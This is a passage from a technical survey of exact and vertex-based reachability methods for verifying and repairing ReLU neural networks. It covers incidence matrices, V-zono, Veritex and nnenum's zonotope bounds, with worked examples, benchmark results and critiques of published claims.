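The cut z1 = 0 separates the positive vertices A and B from the negative vertices C and D, and it crosses the edges A-D and B-C. From A to D, z1 falls from 1.5 to −0.5 and reaches 0 three quarters of the way, at P = (−0.5, 1). From B to C, it reaches 0 a quarter of the way, at Q = (0.5, −1).

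To update the matrix after a cut, the program adds a column for each new vertex. The vertex lies on the facets that both ends of its edge share, so its column has a 1 wherever both of their columns do. The program also adds a row for the new facet made by the cut, with a 1 for each new vertex and a 0 for each old one. For the positive side, it deletes the columns of the negative vertices and then every old row that no longer has a 1 under a positive vertex. For the negative side, it does the same with the signs swapped.

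The positive side, where z1 ≥ 0, has the matrix

| Facet | A | B | P | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 = 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| x2 = 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| x2 = −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| z1 = 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

and the negative side has the matrix

| Facet | C | D | P | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 = −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| x2 = 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| x2 = −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| z1 = 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

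### The second cut

On the positive side, z2 is 0.5 at A, 1.5 at B, −1 at P and 1 at Q, so it is negative only at P. P shares one facet with A and another with Q, so the cut z2 = 0 crosses the edges A-P and P-Q, creating new vertices at (0.5, 1) and (0, 0). Replacing P with these vertices gives a pentagon on which both neurons are active, so y = 2·x1. The other side of the cut is a triangle.

On the negative side of the first cut, Q is the only vertex with a positive z2, and the second cut adds (0, 0) and (−0.5, −1). This gives four pieces:

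| Signs | Vertices in the input square | Output y | y at these vertices |
|---|---|---|---|
| z1 ≥ 0, z2 ≥ 0 | (1, 1), (1, −1), (0.5, −1), (0, 0), (0.5, 1) | 2·x1 | 2, 2, 1, 0, 1 |
| z1 ≥ 0, z2 ≤ 0 | (−0.5, 1), (0, 0), (0.5, 1) | x1 + x2/2 | 0, 0, 1 |
| z1 ≤ 0, z2 ≥ 0 | (0.5, −1), (0, 0), (−0.5, −1) | x1 − x2/2 | 1, 0, 0 |
| z1 ≤ 0, z2 ≤ 0 | (−1, −1), (−1, 1), (−0.5, 1), (0, 0), (−0.5, −1) | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |

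The reachable set is [0, 2], the same as with exact stars, and y never reaches 2.45.

After each cut, the algorithm in the convolutional paper rechecks which of the remaining neurons are unstable on each new piece. This takes little computation because it only requires looking at signs, and it avoids the empty pieces that the published star algorithm can produce.

### When a cut passes through a vertex

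A cut can also pass through an existing vertex, where z = 0. That vertex belongs to both sides, keeps its column, and gets a 1 in the new row.

Suppose the hidden layer had a third neuron with z3 = x2. The line z3 = 0 passes through the pentagon's vertex (0, 0) and crosses the edge from A to B at (1, 0). The upper side has the old vertices (1, 1), (0.5, 1) and (0, 0) and the new vertex (1, 0). The old facet z1 = 0, which runs from (0, 0) to (0.5, −1), touches the upper side only at (0, 0), so it is not a facet there. The update rule deletes its row because the row has a 1 under the vertex where z3 = 0 but none under a vertex where z3 > 0.

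This is common in networks without biases, like the running example, because every neuron is 0 at the input x = 0. If the input set contains this point, every cut passes through it.

In three or more dimensions, repeated cuts through one vertex can leave it on more facets than there are dimensions. Such a vertex is called degenerate. The apex of a square pyramid, for example, lies on four facets. In five or more dimensions, degenerate vertices can make the number of shared facets misleading as a test for whether two vertices are joined by an edge. In the five-dimensional product of a square and a square pyramid, two vertices that combine opposite corners of the square with the pyramid's apex share the four facets that come from the pyramid's sloping faces. The ends of an edge in five dimensions must share at least four facets, so these two vertices pass the test even though the line between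 them is a diagonal of the square.

A stricter test always works. Two vertices form an edge exactly when no third vertex lies on all the facets they share. In this example, the other two corners of the square lie on the same four facets, so the test correctly rejects the diagonal. It takes longer than counting but still needs no LP.

The face lattice also needs special treatment of zero vertices. The search described in the convolutional paper starts from edges with one positive and one negative end. If a line cuts a square along its diagonal, no edge has such ends, and the search would find nothing to cut. A correct program therefore has to start from the zero vertices as well. Rounding makes this harder because a value that should be 0 may come out as 10⁻¹⁷, so the program needs a tolerance for treating small values as 0.

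### From a piece back to its inputs

Each piece comes with its linear region and the affine map y = Mx + d that the network computes there. The incidence matrix describes the shape of the region, and M and d map its vertices to the current layer. Yang and colleagues do this slightly differently in the convolutional paper, storing a second list that gives the input vertex for each vertex of the piece. When a cut creates a vertex, the program places it the same fraction of the way along the edge in both lists. In the running example, P is three quarters of the way from A to D. Since z2 falls from 0.5 to −1.5 along that edge, z2 is −1 at P.

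The two lists have to keep the same length even when ReLU flattens a piece. On the side where z1 ≤ 0, the hidden values (0, z2) at C, D, P and Q are (0, −0.5), (0, −1.5), (0, −1) and (0, 1). All four lie on a segment with ends D and Q. Those two points are enough to describe the segment, but describing the quadrilateral of inputs takes all four vertices. The method therefore keeps C and P, so it can continue to use the incidence matrix in later layers. For a piece of an ACAS Xu input box, the matrix still describes a five-dimensional polytope, even though each vertex has 50 coordinates in a hidden layer.

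The same cut also finds the unsafe inputs. With the limit lowered to 1.8, the program cuts the pentagon along y = 1.8. It keeps the vertices A and B, where y = 2, and adds (0.9, 1) and (0.9, −1). These four points are the corners of the unsafe strip. If the unsafe region has several inequalities, as in property 3 of ACAS Xu, the program makes one cut for each, and a piece is safe if nothing is left of it.

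### The number of inputs

These methods need an input set with few vertices to start from. An ACAS Xu box has 32 vertices and 10 facets. Each further input adds two facets but doubles the number of vertices. A box with 20 inputs has 1,048,576 vertices, and its incidence matrix has about 42 million entries before the first cut. A box with 784 free pixels has 2^784 vertices, which is too many to list.

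Other shapes help little. The cross-polytope has only 1,568 vertices in 784 dimensions, but it has 2^784 facets, and the matrix has a row for each facet. A simplex, which generalises the triangle and the tetrahedron, has 785 vertices and 785 facets. But every pair of its vertices forms an edge, so a cut with 392 vertices on one side and 393 on the other creates 154,056 new vertices.

The MNIST test with all pixels free showed that a star with 784 variables does not have this problem. The vertex methods avoid solving LPs only when the network has few inputs or when few inputs vary in the input set.

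### Convolutional networks

The convolutional version takes the second option. Yang and colleagues let each colour channel of selected pixels vary by up to ε and keep the rest of the image fixed. In their tests they perturbed one pixel at a time, which for a colour image gives a three-dimensional box with 8 vertices and 6 facets, regardless of image size. Perturbing five pixels would give 32,768 vertices.

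The affine layers only change the coordinates of the vertices, but max pooling needs cuts. In a block of four pixels with values x1 to x4, which pixel has the largest value can change wherever two values are equal, which gives six hyperplanes of the form xi − xj = 0. The program tests these as it tests ReLU hyperplanes, by checking the sign of xi − xj at each vertex. After each cut, it drops the smaller of the two values from the vertices on each side, until one value per block is left.

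The paper gives 2^(3n) as the maximum number of pieces for n blocks. Any of the four values in a block can be the largest, so 4^n = 2^(2n) pieces would be enough. The higher figure probably comes from finding each maximum through three successive comparisons. Two pieces can then have the same largest value and differ only in which of the smaller values was eliminated first.

Since exact analysis is still slow for larger input sets, the paper adds a fast variant. It ranks the neurons in each layer by the gradient of the output with respect to them and treats only the top-ranked ones exactly. At each remaining unstable neuron, it splits the set and keeps only the part with more vertices. The user sets the share of neurons treated exactly, which the paper calls the relaxation factor.

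For one pixel of an image from CIFAR-10, the method produced these numbers of output sets:

| ε | Factor 0.01 | Factor 0.4 | Factor 1 (exact) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 124 sets in 5.3 s | 4,109 sets in 12.5 s | 42,931 sets in 48.7 s |
| 0.06 | 126 sets in 5.2 s | 22,902 sets in 37.0 s | 766,849 sets in 765.5 s |
| 0.10 | 143 sets in 5.2 s | 44,986 sets in 66.4 s | 2,722,864 sets in 2,930.1 s |

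The exact method handles roughly 1,000 sets per second, but perturbing a single pixel can produce millions of sets. When ε increases from 0.02 to 0.10, the volume of the input box grows by a factor of 125 and the number of sets by a factor of 63. This growth is roughly in line with the bound that Hanin and Rolnick proved for random networks, which is proportional to the volume.

The fast variant computes an under-approximation, a set that lies inside the reachable set. Every unsafe output in it is real, so it is useful for finding counterexamples. It can't prove safety, because the unsafe outputs may be in a part that the program discarded. The paper calls this variant sound, but it isn't sound in the usual verification sense. In the paper's plots, the under-approximation traced the outline of the exact set well even with a factor of 0.01, although each plot shows only two of the ten outputs.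 Only the fast variant was practical for VGG16, a large image classifier, so those results come from searches for adversarial examples and don't prove safety.

Yang and colleagues also compared the exact version with other tools on 100 CIFAR-10 images, changing one sensitive pixel by up to 0.01, 0.05, 0.10 or 0.15. The exact version decided every case within the one-hour limit. NNV's exact method completed only the smallest change and ran out of memory (128 GB) on the larger ones. Some over-approximations, including DeepZ and DeepPoly, were faster but mostly returned "unknown". The test varies only three input values, which suits a vertex method very well, and it doesn't show how the tools would compare if the whole image could change.

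### A vertex list without stored faces

Zago, Camponogara and Antonelo (2023), in *Vertex-based reachability analysis for verifying ReLU deep neural networks*, start from a plain vertex list and recompute the edges in every layer. Two vertices form an edge if every weighted average of vertices that equals their midpoint includes both of them. In the input square, the midpoint of A and C is (0, 0), which is also the midpoint of B and D, so A-C is not an edge. The method checks each pair with a small mixed-integer linear program (MILP), in which a binary variable selects which of the two vertices to leave out. The 32 vertices of an ACAS Xu box already make 496 pairs to check.

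The program then finds all points where an edge crosses the hyperplane z = 0 of any neuron in the layer. It uses an LP to check whether the origin lies in the set and, if so, adds it as a vertex. It then sorts the points by their signs, which gives one piece for each pattern of active and inactive neurons, and applies ReLU. This works on the running example, where the edges of the tilted rectangle cross the axes at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), and these points together with the origin complete all four pieces.

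Zago and colleagues present the method as exact, but the published steps miss vertices in three or more dimensions. Consider a layer that applies ReLU directly to three inputs between −1 and 1. The piece where all three are positive is a cube with 8 vertices. The method finds five of them, namely one corner of the input cube, three points where the input cube's edges cross a hyperplane, and the origin. It misses (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), where two hyperplanes meet on a facet of the input cube and no edge of that cube passes. The five points enclose only half the volume of the piece. The input (0.9, 0.1, 0.1), for example, produces an output outside the computed set.

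The proof by induction is wrong because it extends a correct result about one hyperplane to all of them, although each cut creates new edges that the next hyperplane can cross. Cutting along one neuron at a time, as the face-lattice and incidence-matrix methods do, avoids the problem. Without such a correction, the method could classify an unsafe network as safe.

The tests could not have revealed this, because a computed set with missing outputs still satisfies a property that is true. Zago and colleagues tested only property 1 of ACAS Xu, with a 24-hour limit, and their program reported that it holds for 43 of the 45 networks. Katz and colleagues had already proved it for 41. In the same test, ExactReach, the half-space method of 2017, finished none of the networks, while MaxSens and AI2 finished all of them but did not prove the property for any. Reluplex also finished none, which is hard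 to reconcile with the 41 proofs of 2017. Zago and colleagues ran Julia reimplementations of the competing methods, which may explain the discrepancy. They did not compare their method with the face lattice or the incidence matrix.

Their most useful result concerns merging. Besides the exact method, they tried two over-approximations. One replaces all the pieces after each layer with their convex hull, and the other merges the pieces in small groups. On one ACAS Xu network, starting from the 32 vertices of the input box, the counts were as follows:

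| Merging | Sets, layer 2 | Vertices, layer 2 | Sets, layer 3 | Vertices, layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42 | 580 | 149 | 2,502 |
| Groups of two | 21 | 580 | 117 | 21,977 |
| Groups of four | 11 | 580 | 78 | 85,404 |
| All into one | 1 | 323 | 1 | 313,286 |

(The paper swaps the labels for groups of two and four, but 42 sets in groups of four make 11, not 21.) The missing vertices probably make all these counts too low, but merging clearly reduces the number of sets and greatly increases the number of vertices. As a result, the over-approximation with a single set took longer than the method without merging. The number of vertices probably grows because each separate piece is the image of a five-dimensional region, while the convex hull of many pieces can extend in far more of the layer's 50 dimensions, where a hyperplane crosses many more edges.

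## Discarding safe pieces early with V-zono

Exact analysis with vertices follows every piece to the last layer, even if its outputs stay far from the unsafe region. In the running example, three of the four pieces produce outputs of at most 1, and a rough estimate would be enough to show that they stay below 2.45. In 2021, the first version of Yang and colleagues' paper on network repair added such an estimate to the incidence-matrix method. Before the algorithm splits a piece further, it encloses all the outputs the piece can still produce. If the enclosure does not intersect the unsafe region, the algorithm discards the piece.

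An ordinary zonotope doesn't suit this purpose well, because it is symmetric about a point and a piece left over from several cuts usually isn't. Yang and colleagues introduced V-zono, which starts from the piece's vertices and then grows like a zonotope.

### Vertices that come in pairs

V-zono replaces an unstable ReLU with DeepZ's parallelogram, which allows any output between s·z and s·z + 2m, where s = u/(u − l) and m = −u·l/(2(u − l)).

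In a plain vertex list, each relaxed neuron doubles the number of vertices, because every existing vertex produces one on the lower line and one on the upper line. If a piece with 32 vertices enters an ACAS Xu layer and 30 of its 50 neurons are unstable, the list grows to 32 × 2^30, or about 34 billion vertices.

However, the two copies of a vertex differ only in that neuron's coordinate, and always by 2m. A program can therefore store the midpoint of each pair and store the offset m once for the whole set.

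A V-zono has p base vertices v1, …, vp and n base vectors w1, …, wn. It represents the convex hull of all the points

vi ± w1 ± w2 ± … ± wn,

with every base vertex and every combination of signs. There are p × 2^n such points, but the program stores only p + n vectors, which is 62 in the ACAS Xu example. The same set consists of all points

λ1·v1 + … + λp·vp + e1·w1 + … + en·wn,

where the weights λi are at least 0 and add up to 1, and each factor ej lies in [−1, 1]. The terms with λ form a polytope in vertex representation, and the terms with e form a zonotope centred at the origin. A V-zono with one base vertex is an ordinary zonotope, and one without base vectors is a vertex list.

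### Passing a V-zono through a layer

An affine map with weights W and bias b changes each base vertex v to Wv + b and each base vector w to Ww. The bias applies only to the base vertices because the base vectors are offsets from them.

A neuron's bounds can be computed from a V-zono without solving an LP. The upper bound is the largest value of the neuron's coordinate among the base vertices, plus the sum of the absolute values of that coordinate in the base vectors. The lower bound is the smallest value among the base vertices minus the same sum. Both bounds are exact for the V-zono because the base vertex and the signs of the base vectors can be chosen independently.

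For an unstable neuron, the ReLU step makes three changes:

- In every base vertex, it replaces the neuron's coordinate t by s·t + m.
- In every base vector, it replaces the coordinate t by s·t.
- It adds a new base vector with m in this coordinate and 0 everywhere else.

This gives the parallelogram. If a point of the old set has value z in this coordinate, the changes to the base vertices and the old base vectors turn z into s·z + m, because the weights λi add up to 1. The new base vector then moves this value up or down by at most m, so the result covers everything from s·z to s·z + 2m. This range includes ReLU(z), so the step is sound. If a neuron is inactive on the whole set, the program sets its coordinate to 0 in all base vertices and base vectors.

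The star set's triangle is tighter, but it would not allow this compression. Its height is zero at z = l and z = u and greatest at z = 0, so each vertex would need its own offset. The program would also have to find new vertices where edges cross z = 0.

### The uncut square

In the running example, both neurons have s = 0.5 and m = 0.375 on the full input square. The four corners become the base vertices

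(1.125, 0.625), (0.625, 1.125), (−0.375, 0.125) and (0.125, −0.375),

and the base vectors are (0.375, 0) and (0, 0.375). The output adds the two coordinates, which gives 1.75 at the first two base vertices and −0.25 at the others. The base vectors can change it by 0.75 in either direction, so the range is [−1, 2.5], the same as with the zonotope. The ranges have to agree because the input square is itself a zonotope.

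This V-zono represents 4 × 4 = 16 points, but only eight of them are corners of the set. For example, subtracting both base vectors from the first base vertex gives (0.75, 0.25), which lies inside the set. Such points don't change the convex hull, and they take up no memory because the program never writes out the combinations.

If the unsafe region is a single half-space a·y ≥ g, the V-zono is safe when the largest value of a·v among its base vertices, plus the sum of |a·w| over its base vectors, is below g. If the unsafe region is defined by several inequalities, the V-zono is safe if at least one of them fails at every point of the V-zono. For property 3 of ACAS Xu, for example, a piece is safe if one of the other scores is always lower than the score for "clear of conflict". When no single inequality proves the piece safe, a program can solve an LP over the weights and factors, or treat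 the piece as undecided and split it.

### Depth-first search

The algorithm keeps a stack of exact pieces, each stored as vertices with an incidence matrix, and starts with the input set. It repeats these steps until the stack is empty:

1. Take the top piece from the stack and use its vertices in the current layer as the base vertices of a V-zono with no base vectors.
2. Pass the V-zono through the remaining layers.
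3. If the result misses the unsafe region, discard the piece.
4. Otherwise go back to the exact piece, split it at the unstable neurons of the next layer, and put the resulting pieces on the stack.

The program throws the V-zono away after each test, so its errors don't carry over to the smaller pieces. The test for each smaller piece starts from that piece's exact vertices one layer later, so there are fewer layers left to relax. If a piece reaches the output without being discarded, the program compares it exactly with the unsafe region. The search is therefore complete, while a single V-zono pass is only sound.

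Searching depth-first also saves memory, because the program follows one piece to the end before it returns to the others. Suppose each layer splits every piece into ten. A program that finished each layer before starting the next would hold 100,000 pieces after five layers. A depth-first search would hold at most 46, the current piece plus nine waiting pieces from each of the five splits.

The search no longer finds the whole reachable set, because it doesn't compute the exact outputs of the pieces it discards. Those pieces produce no unsafe outputs, and the search follows all the others to the end, so it still finds the exact unsafe region and the inputs that lead to it.

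### One cut is enough

The running example has only one hidden layer, so splitting on every neuron in it would complete the exact analysis. Stopping after the first neuron shows what V-zono saves in a larger network. The cut z1 = 0 divides the square into a positive half with vertices A, B, P and Q and a negative half with vertices C, D, P and Q.

On the positive half, the first neuron is active, and z2 ranges from −1 to 1.5. Only the second neuron needs relaxing, with s = 0.6 and m = 0.3. The middle of the band for the output is z1 + 0.6·z2 + 0.3:

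| | A | B | P | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| z2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | −1 | 1 |
| Middle of the band | 2.1 | 1.7 | −0.3 | 0.9 |

The base vector adds or subtracts 0.3, so the output range is [−0.6, 2.4].

On the negative half, the first neuron outputs 0 and z2 ranges from −1.5 to 1, which gives s = 0.4 and m = 0.3. The middle of the band is 0.1 at C, −0.3 at D, −0.1 at P and 0.7 at Q, so the output range is [−0.6, 1]. Both halves' output ranges stay below 2.45, so the algorithm discards both halves and proves the property after one cut.

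With the limit lowered to 1.8, the algorithm discards only the negative half, without cutting it. It cuts the positive half again, along z2 = 0, and finds the same unsafe strip x1 ≥ 0.9 as the full exact analysis.

The example doesn't show V-zono's advantage over a zonotope. A zonotope that starts from the smallest box around the positive half also gives an upper bound of 2.4, because the box and the half share the corner A, where the bound is reached. The advantage should be greater after many cuts, when a piece can be a sliver that fills little of its box.

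Each additional free input doubles the number of base vertices V-zono starts from, a weakness it shares with the vertex methods it extends.

### The rocket lander and HorizontalCAS

Yang and colleagues compared the depth-first search with the incidence-matrix method alone on two sets of networks. One set consists of controllers for a simulated rocket that must land upright on a moving barge. They describe these networks as having 9 inputs, 5 hidden layers of 20 ReLU neurons, and 3 outputs that control the main engine's power, its angle and the side thrusters. The first safety property requires the controller to use either the engine angle or the side thrusters to counter the tilt when the rocket leans 6 to 20 degrees to one side and is still turning that way. The second property is the same requirement with left and right swapped.

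Each output also passes through a tanh function, which isn't piecewise linear. This doesn't matter for the properties, because they depend only on the signs of the outputs, which tanh preserves.

On these networks, the depth-first search was on average 4.7 times faster than the incidence-matrix method alone and used about 64.5% less memory. The text gives 3.6 as the smallest speed-up, but the running times in the table imply about 3.3. A run that is 4.7 times faster must avoid at least 79% of the exact computation, and more if computing the enclosures takes noticeable time.

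There was no clear gain on the other set, HorizontalCAS, a family of aircraft collision-avoidance networks similar to ACAS Xu. A simple estimate shows when this can happen. Suppose enclosing a piece takes a fraction c of the time needed to analyse it exactly, and the search discards a fraction q of the pieces. The average time per piece is then (c + 1 − q) times the exact analysis time, so the search saves time only if q is greater than c. The fraction c is tiny for a piece that would later split into thousands, but may be as high as 1 for a piece that would split into three.

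Small networks alone can't explain the difference, because the rocket controllers have only 100 hidden neurons. The number of inputs may explain it better. HorizontalCAS networks have three inputs and the rocket controllers have nine, and the number of inputs is the exponent in Hanin and Rolnick's bound. Exact analysis of a HorizontalCAS network therefore probably produces far fewer pieces, so discarding pieces early saves less work. The properties being verified also differ between the two sets of networks, which could matter because a piece that contains unsafe outputs can never be discarded, however tight the enclosure is. To separate these explanations, one would need to count how many pieces the search discards at each layer.

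### Repairing a network

The search was part of a larger project to repair unsafe networks, in which Yang and colleagues alternated between exact reachability analysis and retraining. The analysis finds all unsafe pieces, and their vertices, each with its input and output, become training examples. For each unsafe output, the method finds the nearest point on the boundary of the unsafe region and sets a target slightly beyond it, on the safe side. The network trains towards these targets for 200 epochs before the next analysis. The loop ends when the analysis finds no unsafe outputs, or after 100 rounds.

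In the running example with the limit 1.8, the output is 2 at the two right-hand corners of the unsafe strip and 1.8 at the other two, so training has to lower the output by 0.2 along the right-hand edge. Multiplying both output weights by a number just under 0.9 would do this but would also lower every safe positive output by about a tenth. A second variant, minimal repair, limits such side effects by adding the error on ordinary training data to the loss.

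Yang and colleagues state that the vertices include the unsafe output farthest from the safe region. This is correct if the unsafe region is a single half-space, because the distance to its boundary is then linear. The claim can be false when several inequalities define the unsafe region. Suppose outputs between 1.8 and 2.2 were unsafe and a piece covered exactly that interval. Both of its vertices would lie on the boundary, but the output farthest from the safe region would be the midpoint, 2.0. The repair loss would be 0 even though the network was still unsafe. This could stall the training, but it couldn't produce a false proof, because the loop accepts a network only after another exact analysis.

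They tested the method on the 35 ACAS Xu networks that violate at least one property. (Other papers count 36, a difference they attribute to rounding.) They compared it with ART, which retrains networks using over-approximations of their reachable sets and can also refine these to make them tighter.

| Method | Networks repaired | Lowest accuracy | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ART | 33 of 35 | 88.74% | 94.87% |
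| ART with refinement | 35 of 35 | 90.38% | 96.23% |
| Exact repair | 35 of 35 | 98.66% | 99.74% |
| Exact minimal repair | 35 of 35 | 99.38% | 99.83% |

Accuracy here means agreement with the original network on 5,000 sampled inputs, since the original training data aren't public. The two exact variants differ by about five inputs per network, and Yang and colleagues chose the best of six settings for minimal repair, so the difference means little. The advantage over ART is much larger. Yang and colleagues attribute it to ART's over-approximation, which treats some safe outputs as unsafe and so changes the network more than necessary. Network 2-1 supports this explanation. It already satisfied properties 3 and 4, and exact repair hardly changed its reachable set for them, whereas ART changed the whole set.

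Exact repair averaged 65.5 seconds on 33 of the networks, compared with 71.4 for ART, though its slowest case took 230 seconds and ART's took 100. The other two networks, 1-9 and 2-9, have properties with large input boxes. Exact repair took about two hours on 1-9 and one hour on 2-9, while ART took little more than a minute on each. Discarding safe pieces early might help with problems like these, but the later version of the paper doesn't use V-zono, so these times don't test it.

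The rocket lander's controller learns by trial and error from rewards, so it has no correct outputs to train on. The repair instead starts new landings from the unsafe states that the analysis found and penalises every unsafe action. Yang and colleagues repaired three controllers five times each. All 15 repairs succeeded in 2 to 6 rounds, taking between 302 and 2,633 seconds. The average reward rose in 11 cases, by up to 8.8%, and fell in four. They call the losses trivial, although the largest was 16.5%.

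### Veritex and later repair methods

Yang, Yamaguchi and colleagues present Veritex in *Safety Verification and Repair of Deep Neural Networks*. It is a Python tool that combines the face lattice, the incidence matrix, V-zono and the repair method. According to its documentation (*Veritex*), users choose the set representation when they define a safety property. The tool can also use V-zono alone to over-approximate networks with tanh or sigmoid activations, for which exact splitting isn't possible.

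The documentation also lists the time and hardware needed to repeat the published experiments. Verifying all the test cases takes about 2 minutes, and repairing 33 of the ACAS Xu networks takes about 40 minutes with at least 32 GB of memory. Repairing all 35 takes about 280 minutes on a machine with 48 virtual processors and 384 GB. Exact analysis of the two hard networks therefore takes most of the time and requires the much larger machine. Repeated runs may produce slightly different repaired networks.

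Later work has used Veritex mainly as a baseline. *Repairing Deep Neural Networks Based on Behavior Imitation* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced BIRDNN, which samples inputs from the regions where violations occur instead of computing exact output regions. It gives each unsafe sample the output of a nearby safe one as its new target and retrains the network. On ACAS Xu, BIRDNN took 73.8% to 98.45% less time than Veritex, which spent most of its running time on the exact computation.

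The saving comes at the cost of a weaker guarantee. If a fraction q of the samples was safe before the repair, the repair fixes a fraction u of the unsafe ones and breaks a fraction v of the safe ones, then a large sample puts the probability of a safe output at

q(1 − v) + (1 − q)u.

With q = 0.9, u = 0.95 and v = 0.01, this is 98.6%. Even if the result on the samples were 100%, there could still be a small unsafe region between them, which the exact analysis in Veritex would find.

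Both methods repair only the network's response to a single input. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, point out that such a repair may come too late for a controller in a physical system. A car can be in a safe state but already moving too fast for any action to keep it from hitting an obstacle. Their method, ReachECO, analyses the controller and the physical system together over many steps. When it finds a possible collision, it looks for a different action at that step and, if none helps, goes back one step and tries again.

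ReachECO works on controllers that divide the state space into finitely many cells and use one fixed action in each. Its analysis stores states as boxes that each lie within one cell, so the action is the same throughout a box and there is no ReLU to split. A repair changes the action only in selected cells. Kresse and colleagues prove that the procedure always terminates, whereas the retraining loop in Veritex may reach its round limit without producing a safe network.

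## Using zonotope bounds inside a star-set search

V-zono finds bounds without solving linear programs (LPs), but it starts from a vertex list, which doubles in length with each free input. Star sets avoid this list but need LPs to find bounds. *Improved Geometric Path Enumeration for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks* (Bak, Tran and colleagues, 2020) keeps the exact star-set search and encloses each star in a zonotope. If the zonotope's bounds show that a neuron is stable, the program skips the LPs for that neuron.

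The method is part of nnenum, a verification tool that Stanley Bak wrote in Python. In the talk *Geometric Path Enumeration Methods for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks*, Bak (2020) said that the program at first spent most of its time making unnecessary copies, and then spent most of it solving LPs for the neurons' bounds.

### Finding a sign with one LP

An exact search doesn't need a neuron's bounds. It only needs to know whether the pre-activation z can be negative, positive or both. Bak and colleagues therefore store one known point with each star and pass it through the network along with the set. If z is positive at that point, the program only has to find the minimum of z, which takes one LP instead of two. If the minimum is negative, the neuron is unstable, and the point where the LP found the minimum becomes the known point of the negative half after the cut. (If z is exactly 0 at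 the known point, the program still needs both LPs.)

In the running example, suppose the search starts with the input (1, 1), where z1 = 1.5. Solving one LP gives the minimum of z1, which is −1.5 at (−1, −1), so the neuron is unstable. After the cut, the positive half keeps the point (1, 1), where z2 = 0.5, and the negative half gets (−1, −1), where z2 = −0.5. Each half needs one more LP to show that z2 can also have the other sign. The search solves three LPs in total, whereas computing both bounds each time would take six.

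### A zonotope around each star

The input box is both a star and a zonotope, so the two sets start out equal. Affine maps change both sets in the same way, and so does ReLU once a neuron's sign is fixed, because it then either leaves the coordinate unchanged or sets it to 0. The sets differ only after a cut, which adds a row to the star's predicate but leaves the zonotope unchanged. Since a cut only removes points from the star, the zonotope still contains the star and gives sound bounds.

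Unlike DeepZ, the star-set search never relaxes a ReLU, so its zonotope gains no generators. For ACAS Xu, the zonotope has five generators in every layer, and computing a bound takes five additions. The zonotope also needs almost no extra memory, because its centre and generators are the star's centre and basis vectors. The program stores them once and adds a lower and an upper limit for each factor.

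NNV's quick estimate from the ranges of the predicate variables is the same calculation. But the ranges become outdated as cuts remove parts of the star, so the bounds can be too loose. Suppose the hidden layer of the running example had a third neuron with z3 = x1 + 0.6. On the full input square, z3 ranges from −0.4 to 1.6. Where z1 ≥ 0, x1 is at least −0.5, so z3 is at least 0.1 and the neuron is active. But the zonotope still covers the full square, so its lower bound is still −0.4 and the program has to solve an LP.

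### Factor contraction

A cut may rule out some values of the zonotope's factors, even though the zonotope can't include the cut itself. Bak and colleagues tighten the factors' ranges after every cut, a step they call domain contraction.

Suppose the cut adds the predicate row f·a ≤ g. The program finds the corner v of the factor box where f·a is smallest, by choosing the lower limit of each factor with a positive coefficient and the upper limit of each factor with a negative one. The slack is g − f·v. If it is negative, the piece is empty. Otherwise, factor i can move away from its value at v by at most

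(g − f·v)/|fi|,

because any larger move would use up more than the slack, and moving the other factors can't restore it. If this distance is smaller than the width of the factor's range, the program shortens the range. No LP is needed.

In the running example, the cut z1 ≥ 0 adds the row −a1 − a2/2 ≤ 0. The left side has its minimum, −1.5, at (1, 1), so the slack is 1.5. The factor a1 can therefore move down from 1 by at most 1.5, which narrows its range from [−1, 1] to [−0.5, 1]. The factor a2 could move by 3, but its range is only 2 wide, so it stays the same. Since a1 is x1, the zonotope now gives z3 a lower bound of 0.1, which shows without an LP that the neuron is active throughout this half of the square. The zonotope also gives z2 the range [−1, 1.5], which is exact for this half.

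The contracted box has an area of 3, while the half it encloses has an area of 2. The difference is a triangle that includes the corner (−0.5, −1), where z1 = −1. Inputs in this triangle violate the cut, but a box can't exclude them without also excluding points in the half. A neuron with the pre-activation z1 + 0.5 would be active on the whole half, but its pre-activation at this corner is −0.5, so it would take an LP to show that the neuron is active.

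The other version of contraction uses all the predicate rows at once and solves two LPs per factor to find the smallest possible box. The two versions differ after the second cut, z2 ≥ 0. Adding the rows from both cuts gives −2·a1 ≤ 0, so a1 can't be negative. The simpler version uses only the new row, which has a slack of 1.5 and again allows a1 to be as low as −0.5. On this piece y = 2·a1, so the simpler version gives [−1, 2] for the output and the LP version gives the exact range, [0, 2]. But the LP version needs 10 LPs after every cut for ACAS Xu, and would need 1,568 for an image with 784 free pixels.

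### The gain from each change

Bak and colleagues introduced their changes one at a time and tested each on properties 1 to 4 of ACAS Xu for all 45 networks, a total of 180 problems, with a limit of ten minutes per problem. They ran the tests on a laptop with a six-core 2.7 GHz Xeon processor and 32 GB of memory, using the free library GLPK as the LP solver.

The table below gives the number of problems solved and the sums of the running times in the paper's appendix. The sums are approximate because the appendix gives most times in whole seconds. The last column covers the 14 networks on which the search could prove property 1 without zonotopes.

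| Change, added to those above | Solved, of 180 | Property 3, 45 networks (s) | Property 1, 14 networks (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 90 | 3,500 | – |
| Depth-first search | 124 | 3,370 | – |
| Two LPs for the bounds, instead of testing two cut copies for emptiness | 131 | 1,640 | – |
| A known point for each star | 147 | 810 | 5,740 |
| Zonotope bounds | 147 | 430 | 5,740 |
| Bounds for the whole layer before the first cut | 152 | 330 | 4,160 |
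| Contraction, simpler version | 166 | 310 | 1,740 |
| 12 threads | 180 | 93 | 370 |

Zonotope bounds alone nearly halved the time for property 3 but saved no time on property 1. Property 1 has a much larger input box, so the search probably makes more cuts on the way to each output piece. The piece then fills only a small part of the box that the zonotope still describes, and the zonotope's bounds usually include 0 even when the neuron is stable. Contraction corrects this, and it made the search 2.4 times faster on property 1 but only about 8% faster on property 3.

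The LP version of contraction took about 2,590 seconds on the 14 networks for property 1, longer than the simpler version. On property 3 it took about 470 seconds, longer than with no contraction.

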